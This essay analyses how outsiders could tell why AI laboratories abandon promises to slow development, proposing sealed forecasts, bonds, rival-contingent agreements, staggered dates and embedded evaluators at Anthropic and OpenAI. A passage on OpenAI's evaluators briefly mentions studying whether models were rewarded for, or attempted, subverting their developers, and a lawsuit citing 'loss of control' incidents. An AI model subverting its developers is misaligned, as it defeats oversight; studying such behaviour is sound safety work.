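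Anthropic's policy contains a conditional plan that may soon be tested. Its promise to delay applies to highly capable models, and one way to meet that definition is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

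The measurement is too uncertain to settle the matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure in an earlier company document was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, its duty to delay also depends on whether it is in the lead and how strong its safety argument is, and the company judges both. Amodei described the steps Anthropic announced in November as "voluntary and unilateral", so the training delay doesn't show that the company was carrying out this plan.

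Dated private forecasts would help where a plan leaves room for argument. The laboratory leaders who will decide whether to slow down would regularly write down how likely they think a disaster is, how much slowing down would reduce that chance, how long the safeguards will take and whether rivals will slow down too. An outside party would keep the answers sealed. If the laboratory then dropped its promise while its leaders' estimates stayed the same, changed beliefs and competition would both look unlikely as explanations.

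They should also estimate the chance that their own laboratory will keep its promise. Someone who is present-biased but unaware of it will give a high figure, and someone who is bluffing will privately give a low one. A sincere person who knows about the bias or expects rivals to carry on could also give a low figure, so interpreting it requires the other answers.

These forecasts must come from the people with the power to decide. At Anthropic that group is small and fairly stable, because a single share gives the founders together 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus. Staff opinion is a poor substitute. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February risk report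 did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about model use had too few respondents and overly broad questions.

Executives who make forecasts also need a reason to be honest. If a low estimate of the danger could embarrass the company in court, they will record a high one. Sealing the estimates for several years would help, but a court might still order the company to produce them.

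### Bonds

A laboratory could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it didn't slow down. In the opening example, the threat of losing more than 1 would make all four laboratories slow down on the due date. So we couldn't infer a laboratory's motive from whether it kept its promise after posting a bond that large.

A laboratory's willingness to post the bond reveals more. Suppose the bond is worth 2. When the laboratories make their promises, the present-biased one expects to gain 2 from slowing, and the two that will later change their beliefs or face unexpected competition each expect to gain 4. All three can post the bond without expecting to lose it. The bluffer knows it will have to either slow down, at a loss of 1, or forfeit 2, so it refuses unless the goodwill from posting the bond is worth more than 1.

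Bonds can separate present bias from the other sincere motives if the laboratory also states each month how much money it would give up later to postpone the slowdown by a month. If the laboratory is present-biased, this price should jump when the slowdown becomes immediate, whereas news can raise or lower it at any time. Like Strack and Taubinsky's pricing method, this test requires the money's value to the laboratory to stay the same throughout.

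The bond must be large enough to matter. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a $100 million bond would have been less than 0.1% of that. Forfeiting it would also cost every shareholder money, even though the founders made the decision. A bond secured on the founders' shares would be a better test of their intentions. In either case, a neutral party has to hold the bond and decide whether the slowdown happened.

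### Offers that depend on rivals

A laboratory under race pressure should be willing to sign an agreement that takes effect only once its rivals have signed too, because it then risks nothing by signing first. In the earlier example, such a laboratory would gain 4 if all slowed together. A laboratory that has come to think slowing achieves little would refuse, because it would lose 1 even if everyone took part.

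An insincere laboratory may sign if it expects another to refuse. With four rivals who are each 70 per cent likely to sign, as in the earlier example, the agreement has only a 24 per cent chance of taking effect. The expected loss from signing is then 0.24, which a small gain in goodwill would outweigh. One solution is to keep signatures secret unless everyone signs, so that nobody gets credit for a failed agreement. Researchers would then learn less from the failures, unless the person holding the signatures could release them much later.

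Public answers to a hypothetical question would be a weaker version of this test, because answering commits nobody to anything. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, a question from the blogger Scott Alexander. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. A pause that included those states would remove the first objection but not the second, so his answer would show how much of his opposition depends on competition.

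A real agreement would need a list of the rivals that matter, including Chinese ones, and a way to check that each had slowed. It might also need governments' permission, since competition law restricts agreements between companies to limit production.

### Staggered dates

In a staggered design, several laboratories make the same commitment but draw lots for different start dates, such as March, June and September. If reassuring evidence arrives in February, laboratories that respond to evidence should reconsider at about the same time, regardless of start date. If the laboratories are present-biased, the one due to start in March should back out while the others still intend to go ahead. Giné, Goldberg and colleagues used randomization similarly in their Malawi study.

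If exactly one of three laboratories backs out in each round, it will be the one closest to its start date a third of the time by luck alone. Luck would produce that result four rounds in a row only one time in 81. But four rounds could take years, and the calculation holds only if the laboratories decide separately. The EU's two dates for high-risk duties don't meet this condition, because the legislature moved both in a single law.

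Staggered dates give laboratories that start later a temporary advantage, which puts pressure on those that start first, so the slowdowns would have to be short. A laboratory preparing for an early date may also learn sooner how hard the safeguards are to build, which would count as belief updating even though it coincided with the deadline. An insincere laboratory might wait until its date was close to back out, so researchers would need evidence of preparation to distinguish it from a present-biased one.

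### Records from inside the companies

These designs would help with future promises. The evidence about earlier ones is mostly in private records.

Board minutes may show what directors knew before they voted and which objections they raised. Anthropic's minutes from early 2026 might show whether its board discussed rivals, failed tests or an imminent need to pause. But minutes are often brief, and the people who write them know that a court may read them. The forecasts and budgets that executives gave the board would probably reveal more, particularly whether the budgets allowed for a pause.

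Litigation can force companies to hand over such documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, internal messages could show how managers weighed safety against release dates. However, each side would choose documents that support its claims, and the case is more about OpenAI's incidents than its reasons for revising its framework in 2025.

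Congress may obtain more evidence. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. A committee could ask for the drafts of a safety policy and the messages about them, which would bear more directly on motive than anything in the California case.

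Securities filings are better evidence of a company's circumstances than of its motives. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its cash, its voting arrangements and the training delay. Risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but page counts are weak evidence of what the founders believe. Anthropic is now listed and will have to report regularly, so changes between filings could help show when its plans or its official view of a risk changed.

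### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could see some of this evidence while companies are still making decisions. Before 2026, outside access was more limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal trials of pre-release testing. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The existing documents are the most useful for studying motives, since nobody wrote them for the reviewer.

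By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. The METR employees cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information.

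Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval, but get less information. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.

METR's best-known work at Anthropic, a study of how fast the company's AI was improving, was separate from the embedded programme. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it "began well before" the programme, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment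 for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

For this study, METR saw training and computing data, results from unreleased models and the company's forecasts for future models, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Such dated forecasts would help test whether a company's beliefs changed, though these covered how models would perform, not whether slowing down was worthwhile.

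Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but it would not justify hiding a director's forecast of whether the company would keep its promise.

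### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

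Evaluators have narrower access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September.

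Apollo's terms would make it hard to publish evidence of motive. It can ask for explanations, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that managers had never intended to keep a promise and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the employee had said. At Anthropic, the exclusion of privileged information could have a similar effect if lawyers advised the board on changing the policy.

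Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, whereas these evaluators can only investigate and report. If AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. The Chinese site 凤凰网 relayed her comments in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). The power to stop a model matters a great deal for safety but less for working out motives, which requires the power to see and publish evidence.

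Neither company has announced that its evaluators will study why it changed its promises. The evaluators could do so without revealing technical secrets. A board could give them its contingent plans and sealed forecasts, and the evaluators could later publish only whether the board's decision matched those plans and forecasts.

### What one delay is worth

This evidence would change the probability of each explanation but wouldn't prove any of them. By Bayes' rule, an explanation's new probability is its starting probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

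Suppose an analyst starts by giving each explanation a 25 per cent probability, then observes only a laboratory delay. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Explanation | Chance of a delay that outsiders can verify | Resulting probability | Chance of a delay that they can't verify | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 | 15% |
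| Belief updating | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Race pressure | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Insincerity | 0.2 | 20% | 0.5 | 38% |

Belief updating has the highest likelihood because new evidence of danger would be a direct reason to delay. Race pressure has the lowest because the laboratory is slowing alone. If outsiders can't check the delay, a bluffer loses little by announcing one, so the likelihood for insincerity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The likelihoods then add up to 1.3, and the probability of belief updating falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 38 per cent, the same as insincerity.

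Outsiders can verify only part of Anthropic's November delay, so it falls somewhere between a delay they can check and one they can't. This difference matters more to an analyst who starts out more suspicious. An analyst who initially assigns 40 per cent to insincerity and 20 per cent to each of the other three explanations would lower the probability of insincerity to 33 per cent if the delay can be checked and raise it to 56 per cent if it can't.

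Verification does not help separate present bias from belief updating. With or without it, belief updating ends up two and a half times as likely as present bias, because the assumed probability of delay is 0.5 for a laboratory that updated its beliefs and 0.2 for a present-biased one. An analyst who thought both equally likely to delay would learn nothing from a delay about which explanation was right.

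### Limits

There are few frontier developers, and they share much of their news. If an analyst treated a second delay with the same cause as independent evidence, the probability of belief updating in the verifiable case would rise from 50 to 74 per cent, even though the second delay added little information. Staggered dates help with the problem of shared news, but the number of developers would still be small.

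The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true, but several weak motives may together lead a laboratory to drop a promise. One contingent plan or one bond would not be enough to measure each motive's contribution. Researchers would need to see the motives vary separately, for instance by observing the same laboratory with and without a binding agreement among its rivals.

Laboratories will also know that people are testing them. Once analysts treat preparation as a sign of sincerity, an insincere laboratory has a reason to prepare visibly. It can also record convenient forecasts and accept a bond too small to matter. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own policy, and he worries that companies will give regulators one document and use another for their real decisions. Messages and budgets from before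 anyone proposed these tests are less vulnerable to this problem, but the companies still control most of them.
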